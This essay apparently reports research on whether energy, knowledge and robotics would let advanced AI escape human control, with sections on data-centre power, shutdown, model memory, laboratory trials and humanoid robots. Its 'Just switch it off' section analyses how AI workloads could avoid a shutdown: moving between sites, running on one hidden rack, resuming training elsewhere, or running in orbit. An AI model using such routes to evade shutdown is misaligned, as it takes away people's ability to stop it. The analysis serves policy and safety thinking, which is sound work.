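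### Ways around the grid

Because grid connections take so long, some American developers are building their own gas plants. The plan for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas power generated there and add a grid connection as the site grew. A company with its own plant doesn't have to wait for the grid operator, but it still depends on the gas pipeline. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand, because an AI data centre's demand can change by more than half of its full capacity within a second and turbines sometimes break down. That requires extra turbines at a time when they are scarce. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of these American projects have started clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, and most data centre developers would still prefer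 to connect to the grid.

Nuclear reactors would reduce dependence on fuel deliveries, since a large reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings. Most of the new interest is in small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories and usually produce up to 300 megawatts each. Data centre operators had agreed to buy electricity from projects totalling 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 45 gigawatts by spring 2026, on the condition that the reactors are built, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Supplying 45 gigawatts would take 150 reactors of 300 megawatts each. A reactor also needs licensed operators, and a government regulator can order it to shut down, which makes it one of the easier energy sources for a state to control.

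Solar panels need no fuel, but a site that relies on them needs another source of power at night. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a site using one gigawatt around the clock would need about four gigawatts of panels. To get through 14 hours with little sun, it would also need batteries holding 14 gigawatt-hours, and more for cloudy weeks. Ostrovsky points out that present battery systems run down after a few hours. They are improving, and one data centre operator recently agreed to buy from a battery project four times as large as the previous record. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, but these will mainly smooth sudden changes in demand.

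Data centres in orbit would not need the grid, and in a suitable orbit they would be in sunlight almost all the time. Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the sun receives about 1,360 watts. Panels that convert 22% of this into electricity would have to cover about 3.3 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt. Cooling is harder than on the ground, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so a gigawatt of heat would also need more than a square kilometre of radiator.

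The first tests of data centres in orbit were very small by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 GPU in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. No utility could disconnect such a satellite, and nobody could easily reach it to switch it off by hand. But it would still depend on ground stations for instructions and on rockets for its replacement, and the owners of either could refuse to provide them.

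### "Just switch it off"

Turing's idea of cutting off the electricity is still a common answer to people who fear AI. It has considerable merit because the largest sites are few and easy to find. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their owners can't hide them from satellites because the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors.

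Grid companies also have long experience of cutting off large customers. Many factories pay less for electricity in return for using less when supplies are short, and data centres may do the same. Ostrovsky reports that if American data centres partly shut down at peak times, reducing their annual use by 0.25%, the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts of demand. That reduction is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year.

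But work can move to another site, and an operator may already keep copies of the weights in several countries. Distance adds little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds. If governments cut off all 86 sites, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity would still have electricity, some of it in countries that might not agree to cut it off.

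When a site loses power, its work can move only to another site with spare chips. Agents that had filled New Carlisle would have to displace other customers elsewhere or run in smaller numbers. Cutting off the largest sites would therefore greatly reduce how much AI systems could do, even if it didn't stop them. It would do much less against a small group of agents. One rack of 72 GPUs can run a large model, and at 100 kilowatts it uses about as much electricity as 100 American homes. A gigawatt site has room for thousands of these racks, but a single rack would fit in an ordinary commercial building, where satellite images wouldn't reveal it.

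Training a model is harder to move to another site than running it, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, and could resume from the latest copy elsewhere. Ostrovsky expects companies to connect several data centres by fibre-optic cable when training needs more electricity than one place can provide. Losing one of those sites would delay training and reduce capacity, but would not necessarily end the project.

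The more serious obstacle may be that people need the machines, and Butler's writer made much the same point about steam engines. Hospitals, banks and governments increasingly rent computing from the same companies that run AI, sometimes in the same buildings. In October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services at British banks and the British tax authority, even though Amazon's engineers were working to restore service from the start. A government that deliberately cut off a large site would have to accept similar disruption for as long as the danger lasted, perhaps on uncertain evidence that there was any danger.

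Operators can also stop one program, or withdraw one customer's access, while everything else in the building keeps running. Cutting the electricity matters most when these controls have failed or nobody trusts them. It is likely to work well against a model that runs at one known site and does nothing that outsiders depend on, such as a new model still in training. It would be much less useful against a model already at work in many countries and businesses. Whether people would be willing to cut the power depends on how early they notice a problem and how much they have come to rely on the system.

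### Sunlight and the long run

The argument that AI would have endless fuel is stronger beyond the next few decades. The Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of power from all sources. Data centres may use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of only 0.11 terawatts. In a sunny desert, about 2,300 square kilometres of ordinary solar panels, an area slightly smaller than Luxembourg, could generate those 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year.

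Solar output is already growing much faster than data centres' demand for electricity. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by more than 600 terawatt-hours every year until 2030. Each year's increase is larger than the total growth the agency expects in data centres' electricity use between 2025 and 2030. A shortage of energy as such will therefore not limit AI in the long run.

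Equipment limits how much solar power AI can use. Sunlight is free, but panels, batteries, transformers and transmission lines cost money, and they require factories, materials and people to install them. If data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years, as the IEA projects for the rest of this decade, it would not reach 1% of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts until about 2100. That would require about 15,000 times as much generating equipment as data centres will need in 2030.

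## What machines know and how far that knowledge reaches

The second premise of the popular argument is that an intelligent machine would know far more than a person. Today's models already cover more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime, but the text they learned from lacks much of the knowledge needed to run a laboratory or a factory.

### Weights, context and search

A language model can draw on its weights, the text in front of it and sources it can search. If someone asks it for the capital of Mongolia, the answer usually comes from the weights, though no single weight holds it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes parts of the model as a memory in which a pattern, such as a country's name, brings up the facts associated with it.

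A model's context is the text it works from, including the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents someone has added, and the results of any tools. A model can use a fact in its context without further training, even if the fact is only an hour old. The context can be long. By the end of the coding sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, it was roughly the length of three novels. It is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

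The web pages, databases and company files that a model searches can hold more than its weights and be more up to date, but other people maintain them and can refuse access. Agents have also begun to search their own past work. When a coding agent runs out of room in its context, it replaces the earlier text with a summary, which may leave out why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes from one context to the next and search the full text of earlier contexts.

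### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can reproduce one only by storing it. The calculation is

*stored bits* = *H* − *L*

where *H* is the number of bits it takes to write the strings down, and *L* is the number it takes once the trained model is available to help predict them. A record of 100 coin tosses, for example, takes 100 bits. If a trained model gives the correct sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, someone who has the model needs only 10 more bits to identify it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The model has stored the other 90.

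Morris and colleagues added more strings until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits of computer memory. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the total only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the memory holds nothing that the model can recall.

The measured number of bits stored per weight depends on the test. Li cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for models memorising randomly assigned labels. Morris and colleagues trained models with at most 1.5 billion weights, so applying their figure to the largest models is an extrapolation.

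A language model's training text is far too large for the model to store in full. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 250,000 years to get through that much. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. In experiments with ordinary text, models memorised passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that apply to many passages.

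Patterns can be compact, but isolated facts have to be stored one by one. Someone who knows arithmetic can add any two numbers, but no rule gives the year a particular museum opened. If the year could be anything from about 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size on them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose by about the same amount each time the number of weights doubled.

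Newer models recalled no more of these facts than older ones of the same size, although other research suggests that the number of weights a model needs for a given level of reasoning halves every three and a half months. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably name both the field and one work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. A model has to be larger to recall more obscure facts, or it has to look them up.

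### Compared with human memory

In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap phone. Olin-Ammentorp gets a much higher figure, 59 to 590 terabytes, by assuming 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses that each store 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths.

| What is counted | Estimated storage in gigabytes |
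|---|---|
| An adult's memory, in the estimate Bostrom cites | 0.125 |
| A model with 8 billion weights, at 0.8 to 3.6 bits each | 0.8–3.6 |
| A model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 0.8 to 3.6 bits each | 160–720 |
| A human brain, by counting synapses | 59,000–590,000 |

The highest estimate of how much a person stores is almost five million times the lowest. Even the small model stores several times as much as a person if the lowest estimate is right, but the large model stores less than a hundredth as much if the highest is right.

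The estimates measure different things. Figures near a billion bits usually come from memory tests, which show how quickly people take in and forget material such as words and pictures. The synapse count gives the brain's total storage capacity, much of which may hold skills such as seeing and walking, or nothing a person could recall. A model also stores far less information than its size in bits suggests, since a 16-bit weight holds fewer than four bits of information.

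Nobody can say with confidence whether a large model stores more information than a brain. But a large model can recall far more written facts than any person, and that is the kind of knowledge people mean when they argue that what machines know would make advanced AI uniquely dangerous.

### Pooling what copies learn

A large store of facts is less unusual than the ability to share it, because a library also stores more than a person can. Hinton puts more weight on the way identical copies learn together. Suppose that a thousand copies start with the same weights and each processes different documents. The computer running each copy calculates a small change to every weight that would have improved that copy's predictions. The computers then average the changes and apply the result to all the copies:

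*w*′ = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

Here *w* is the old value of a weight, *w*′ is the new one, *n* is the number of copies, and each Δ is the change calculated from one copy's documents. After the update the copies are identical again, and each has gained something from the documents that the other 999 processed.

Copies of a model can pool what they learn because each weight has the same role in every copy. Digital hardware uses extra energy to make this possible. People have to share what they know in words, and Olin-Ammentorp estimates that speech conveys about ten bits per second. At that rate, a speaker would need about 400 years to convey one round of changes to a model with 8 billion weights, which is 128 billion bits at 16 bits per change. Most of those bits add little, so this exaggerates how much the copies learn in one round. Even so, Hinton believes that pooling is why chatbots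 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Organisations pool knowledge too, but each member holds only part of it. The doctors in a hospital together know far more than any one of them does, so a patient may have to see several. Every copy of a model has all of the model's knowledge of medicine, law and chemistry.

Copies also share their mistakes. Li identified related models by how often they gave the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts. A second copy of a model is therefore a weaker check on the first than an independent expert would be.

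In 2026 companies pool learning in this way mainly during training. After release, the weights of the large general-purpose models usually stay the same. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main obstacle to updating them is losing the test results, safety reviews and outside approvals that a released model builds up, rather than the cost of computing. These all apply to one particular set of weights, so they no longer count if an operator changes the weights. The paper explores a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, but part of the case for it remains unproved.

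For now, if one copy of a model spends a week learning how a company keeps its accounts, it doesn't pass that knowledge to other copies through its weights. It can leave notes for them, as the agents that proved Fermat's theorem did, but they have to find and read the notes. A developer can also train its next model on records of what earlier ones did. Training this way is much slower than the hourly synchronisation Bostrom imagined, and it depends on people deciding to do it.

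### Broad knowledge with errors

Exam results give some idea of how broad machines' knowledge is. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025, consists of difficult questions written by specialists in many academic subjects. The best model at the time answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. A human specialist might do well in one subject, but probably no one could reach that score across all of them.

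The two scores are not quite comparable, because tools can let a model search and calculate as well as recall. The exam also consists of questions whose answers specialists already know, and the model still failed to answer about a quarter of them correctly.

A wrong answer does more harm when it looks right. When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a plausible answer anyway. Li used to test new models by asking about an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By April 2026 several leading models could list real challenges from more than one year. Better recall fixed that error, but a model may still invent an answer about a more obscure contest in the same confident tone.

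People who use AI for serious work spend a good deal of time looking for such errors. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures suggest that few of them take the answers on trust, but they don't measure how often the AI is wrong, since careful scientists would check a reliable assistant too.

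Errors matter more to an agent that acts on what it believes. If a plan depends on 20 separate facts, and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. An agent can improve its odds by testing each fact before relying on it, but outside programming and mathematics, testing often takes a lot of time or money.

### Restarting a chip factory from textbooks

Some knowledge is missing from the training text because nobody wrote it down. This tacit knowledge includes the know-how that workers pick up through practice. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses how much of it AI would need to maintain itself. The paper is by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics.

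Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after specific details, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem. An AI that had read every textbook would start from much the same position as the people who were left.

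There is some evidence for Lee's view. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that people discussing how to make more chips in the United States keep bringing up a shortage of workers with the right training. American companies can buy textbooks and much of the same machinery, so something else must be hard to transfer. Lee suspects it is tacit knowledge, although he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

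His example may overstate how much would be lost. A machine's own computer would probably still hold many of its settings, and records of past faults and repairs would survive too. The missing part would be the judgement of people who know what to change when settings that used to work stop producing good chips. An AI that had worked with those people for years might have recorded some of that judgement.

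### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model's knowledge lets beginners do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters.

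The participants all worked independently in a real laboratory during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them safety training but did not teach them techniques or tell them which materials to use. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks from a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it.

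AI seems to have helped people get further, though it did not help more of them finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so they could not rule out that AI had no effect or made success slightly less likely.

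So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Some of the results fit Lee's argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Over the weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

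Other results don't fit so well. Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes a practised eye and careful handling, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. Another task depended largely on facts that a textbook or database could supply, yet the models gave poor help with it and often recommended the wrong materials. Later models may have corrected those mistakes without gaining any tacit knowledge.

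The participants' skill matters too, because a beginner may spend days following a bad suggestion that an expert would often recognise. Four in ten of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. The models they used also came out when the best scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* were far below today's. The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot's knowledge did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is weaker evidence about late 2026.

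### Secret, local and undiscovered facts

Some facts are recorded but not public, such as a company's designs or a government's plans. A model can't learn them from published text, but an agent with permission to search the right files can find them in minutes. This limit therefore depends on how secure the files are, and AI is becoming good at breaking into computers.

Many local facts are not recorded anywhere. The mechanic at a power plant may be the only person who knows that one valve sticks in cold weather. An AI could learn this by asking the mechanic or reading a sensor on the valve, but it would not know it from training.

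AI can't learn an undiscovered fact directly from reading. It can sometimes find one by reasoning, as in mathematics, where AI now proves new theorems. In most of biology and medicine, someone has to do an experiment. Codreanu points out that to confirm a prediction about what a protein does, scientists have to make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that AI has increased the supply of ideas faster than laboratories can test them. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. As Hall notes, the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A backlog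 can also grow for other reasons, such as a shortage of money for experiments.

Machines could do more of the testing themselves, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental testing as expensive and slow, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

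Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments by identifying the most promising ones, though scientists would still have to wait for cells to grow. Cotra thinks that systems much more intelligent than people might discover radically new technology quickly, while Lee expects practical obstacles to slow them down.

### Learning what the text leaves out

Cotra gives two replies to the chip-factory example. Companies could train AI directly in the tacit skills by letting it attempt the work and rewarding good results. Or AI could become good enough at learning in general to start from the textbooks and improve by trial and error, even if it did the job badly at first.

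Somebody has to pay to train machines in particular skills. Lee doubts that such training would make a chip factory much more profitable, because the factory has probably automated most of its routine work already and might not run much faster without people. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply, so any skill that helps companies build more factories is worth a lot of money. Her answer is strongest for chips, but a chip factory also needs thousands of less profitable products. When Collier asked about those, Cotra guessed that general-purpose robots with broad training would have to handle most of them.

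Machines that could learn by trial and error would not need such investment in each skill, and the evidence on whether they can has changed quickly. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and little-known card-based game. In July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played it 30 times. The models had the rulebook and could take notes, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The models tried few of the possible card decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes.

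In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. This doesn't show that the model learned through practice, since a player could spot the card at the outset and need no practice. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence because it uses unfamiliar games and measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player succeeds. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than people to complete levels.

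Agents can also improve during longer and more practical work. *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks based on real work, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. The agent tries a solution, receives detailed feedback and tries again. ByteDance's Doubao (2026) reports that agents used the feedback to improve their results, some gradually.

These tests make Cotra's second reply more plausible than it was in July, but all of them offer faster feedback than a chip factory. A game can respond to a move within seconds, and a bad move costs almost nothing. An advanced chip takes around three months to make, and a ruined batch is expensive. AI could learn faster by studying records of faults that people have already fixed, or by practising in many factories at once. Either way, the companies that own the factories and records would have to give it access.

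## How strong and capable robots are

The third premise of the popular argument is that an intelligent machine's body would be stronger and last longer than a person's. This conflates robots' strength, endurance, dexterity and number. Factory machines can apply far more force than people, but robots are still clumsier than people, there are far fewer of them, and they need chargers and mechanics to keep running.

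### Force

Machines have been stronger than people for more than two centuries. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of mechanical power through the day, a tenth of a horsepower, so a ten-horsepower steam engine of the 1780s could pump as much as a hundred labourers. The strongest factory robots now lift far more than any person can. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and work in places made for people, lift about as much as an ordinary worker should lift.

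| Lifter | Load in kilograms |
|---|---|
| FANUC M-2000iA/2300, a factory arm | 2,300 |
| Hafþór Björnsson's record deadlift, September 2025 | 510 |
| Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid | 50 briefly, 30 repeatedly |
| Apptronik's first Apollo, a humanoid | 25 |
| Recommended limit for a worker in ideal conditions | 23 |
| Unitree's G1, a small humanoid | 2 to 3 per arm |

The robot figures come from the manufacturers, and the limit for workers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

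Engineers measure the strength of a joint as torque, which is force multiplied by distance from the joint. Holding ten kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm takes about 98 newton-metres. A young man's knee can produce roughly 200 to 250 newton-metres. Unitree lists 90 to 120 for the knee of its G1 robot, depending on the version, and about 360 for its larger H1.

A factory arm can be so strong because it has a heavy base anchored to a concrete floor and gets its power through a cable. A humanoid has to carry its own motors and battery and avoid toppling over. If a 70-kilogram robot holds a 25-kilogram box half a metre in front of its feet, it has to shift its body back about 18 centimetres to stay balanced.

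Robots have killed people by accident. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The researcher Larry Layne found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most cases a robot hit somebody while moving under its own control, often during maintenance. Forklifts, which have drivers, kill more American workers in a typical year than robots did in that whole period.

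Factories usually deal with the danger by fencing off strong robot arms, which stop when someone opens a gate. Robots that share a space with people have to move slowly or limit how hard they press. An international specification, ISO/TS 15066, set the limit at 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface and 65 newtons, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, for a face. So a robot that is safe to work beside can't use much of its strength near people.

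Walking robots are harder to make safe. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one. When such a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs to recover. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing fast and hit whoever is nearby. Brooks points out that small humanoids are a poor guide to the danger of large ones, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy to move in the same way.

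The energy of the fall grows even faster. It equals *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every length multiplies *m* by eight and *h* by two, so the robot hits the ground with sixteen times the energy.

Switching off a factory robot arm usually makes it safe, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody. A commenter who appears to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, told Brooks that work on new safety standards was under way and that a robot able to leave its fenced area was about 24 months away. Brooks, who had been too close to a Digit when it fell, was not convinced.

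### Batteries and breakdowns

A robot doesn't get tired, but its battery runs down quickly. The useful work from each kilogram of an energy store is the energy it holds multiplied by the share that a motor or muscle turns into movement. The table uses typical values.

| Store | Watt-hours per kilogram | Share turned into movement | Useful watt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells, with motors and gears | 250 | 80% | 200 |
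| Body fat, with muscles | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Diesel, with a small engine | 12,000 | 30% | 3,600 |

Motors are about four times as efficient as muscles, but fat stores 36 times as much energy as a battery of the same mass. A kilogram of fat therefore provides about nine times as much movement as a kilogram of battery. Someone with 15 kilograms of fat carries about 135 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a body for eight weeks at 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, though hunger would weaken that person long before the fat ran out.

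The humanoid robot maker Figure lists a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery and a running time of about five hours for its third model. That works out to about 460 watts, more than four times what a person uses on average, although people also use several hundred watts during heavy work.

Engines that burn fuel avoid the battery's limits, which is why excavators and tanks can work all day. They are less suitable for a robot that walks among people. The US Marines tested a petrol-powered, four-legged robot for carrying supplies and abandoned it in 2015, partly because the noise would have revealed their position to an enemy.

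A short running time matters little in a factory. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown a humanoid changing its own battery in about three minutes, so a robot with enough spare batteries could work through the night. Away from chargers, it would stop within hours, so a robot that escaped into the countryside would be much easier to wait out than a person.

Breakdowns are harder to solve. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. He thinks such a robot would not pay for itself, however well it worked until then. He also doubts that anyone knows how to manufacture a machine that heals the way a human hand does after a cut.

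Suppose 1,000 robots each work 20 hours a day, break down once every 100 hours on average, and take a mechanic four hours to repair. They would have 200 breakdowns a day, which is full-time work for 100 mechanics. If they broke down once every 10,000 hours, one mechanic could do all the repairs. Makers of industrial arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, but arms have far fewer joints than humanoids and don't fall over.

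Manufacturers publish little about how often humanoid robots fail. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked more than 1,250 hours over about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. Those hours equal about 31 forty-hour weeks, less than one full-time worker works in a year. The forearm, which packs many moving parts and cables into a small space, broke most often. The deployment shows that a humanoid can do repetitive factory work for months with people to repair it, but not what the repairs cost.

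### Touch and grip

Robots could dance before they could reliably load a dishwasher. To dance, a robot mainly has to control its own body, which its makers know in detail and can simulate accurately. When it picks something up, the result also depends on how heavy, soft and slippery the object is.

For example, a gripper that squeezes a glass between two fingers holds it by friction. To keep it from slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

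*N* = *mg* / 2*μ*

where *m* is the mass of the glass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram glass needs about 2.5 newtons per finger when it is dry (*μ* = 0.6) and about 7.4 newtons when it is wet (*μ* = 0.2). A camera may not reveal the difference, and a robot that always squeezes hard will break the more delicate glasses.

People solve this problem largely by touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch sensors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Others respond to stretched skin or gentle pressure, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure force.

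Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numb, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long, even though she could still see them and feel the rest of her hand.

Brooks uses this research to criticise the way companies train humanoids. At the time, Tesla and Figure were relying mainly on videos of people doing chores, hoping that a model would learn dexterity from enough video, much as language models learned to write from enough text. But Brooks argues that learning from raw data has worked only where engineers already had a good way to record and prepare the data. Speech recognition relied on decades of work on telephone signals, image recognition on cameras and studies of the visual cortex, and language models on writing. People have never developed a comparable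 way to record and replay touch, so most of what a hand feels is missing from the videos.

He also suspects that the models learn the wrong thing. The usual method trains a robot to choose its next movement from what its sensors detect at that moment. A person looking for keys in a bag seems instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

One of Brooks's readers raised the good objection that video might turn out to be enough to teach machines dexterity, just as text was enough to teach them language. Sceptics had wrongly said that machines could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things a machine has never seen or felt. The reader also saw a weakness in this comparison, since the internet contains a vast amount of text but no similar store of data about handling objects.

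Another reply is that robots could use different senses from ours. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Collier compared this to self-driving cars, which make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared. When a reader suggested something similar to Brooks, he answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras.

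Robotic surgery partly supports the second reply. For about two decades, most surgeons who operated with the da Vinci robot felt almost nothing through its controls, but they learned to stitch tissue by watching how it stretched. Sight can replace a good deal of touch when the view is clear and the operator is skilled, but it can't guide a hand inside a pocket. Brooks gives tasks of this kind as examples when another reader mentions a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. He accepts that she lives independently, but not that she could do every manual job in a factory.

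### Robot tests in late 2026

Brooks expected the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Robots have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

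Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts this covered, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved. If the robots succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, their true success rate could easily be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If they succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, it would probably be between 95% and 97%. Even at a true rate of 96%, a robot that handled one bracket a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to notice and correct them. The trial also involved only one type of task with rigid parts, so it is weak evidence of how well the robots would handle cables, cloth or an unfamiliar workplace.

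Google DeepMind's laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives success rates for some of the hardest.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

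The results for robots with many-jointed fingers were weaker. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* (humanoid.guide) reports that the previous model, released in July, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but tied a rubbish bag in 44% and screwed in a bulb in only 36%. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up a thread it can barely see, which people do largely by feel. These figures fit Brooks's argument fairly well, although they don't prove that a lack of touch caused the failures.

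General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several in a simulation of the Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts at each task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43.

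Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

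The simulated robot could not wear out, overheat or injure anyone. Simulations also simplify how surfaces stick, slip and bend, so success in simulation might not carry over to a real kitchen, and the simplifications might have caused some of the failures.

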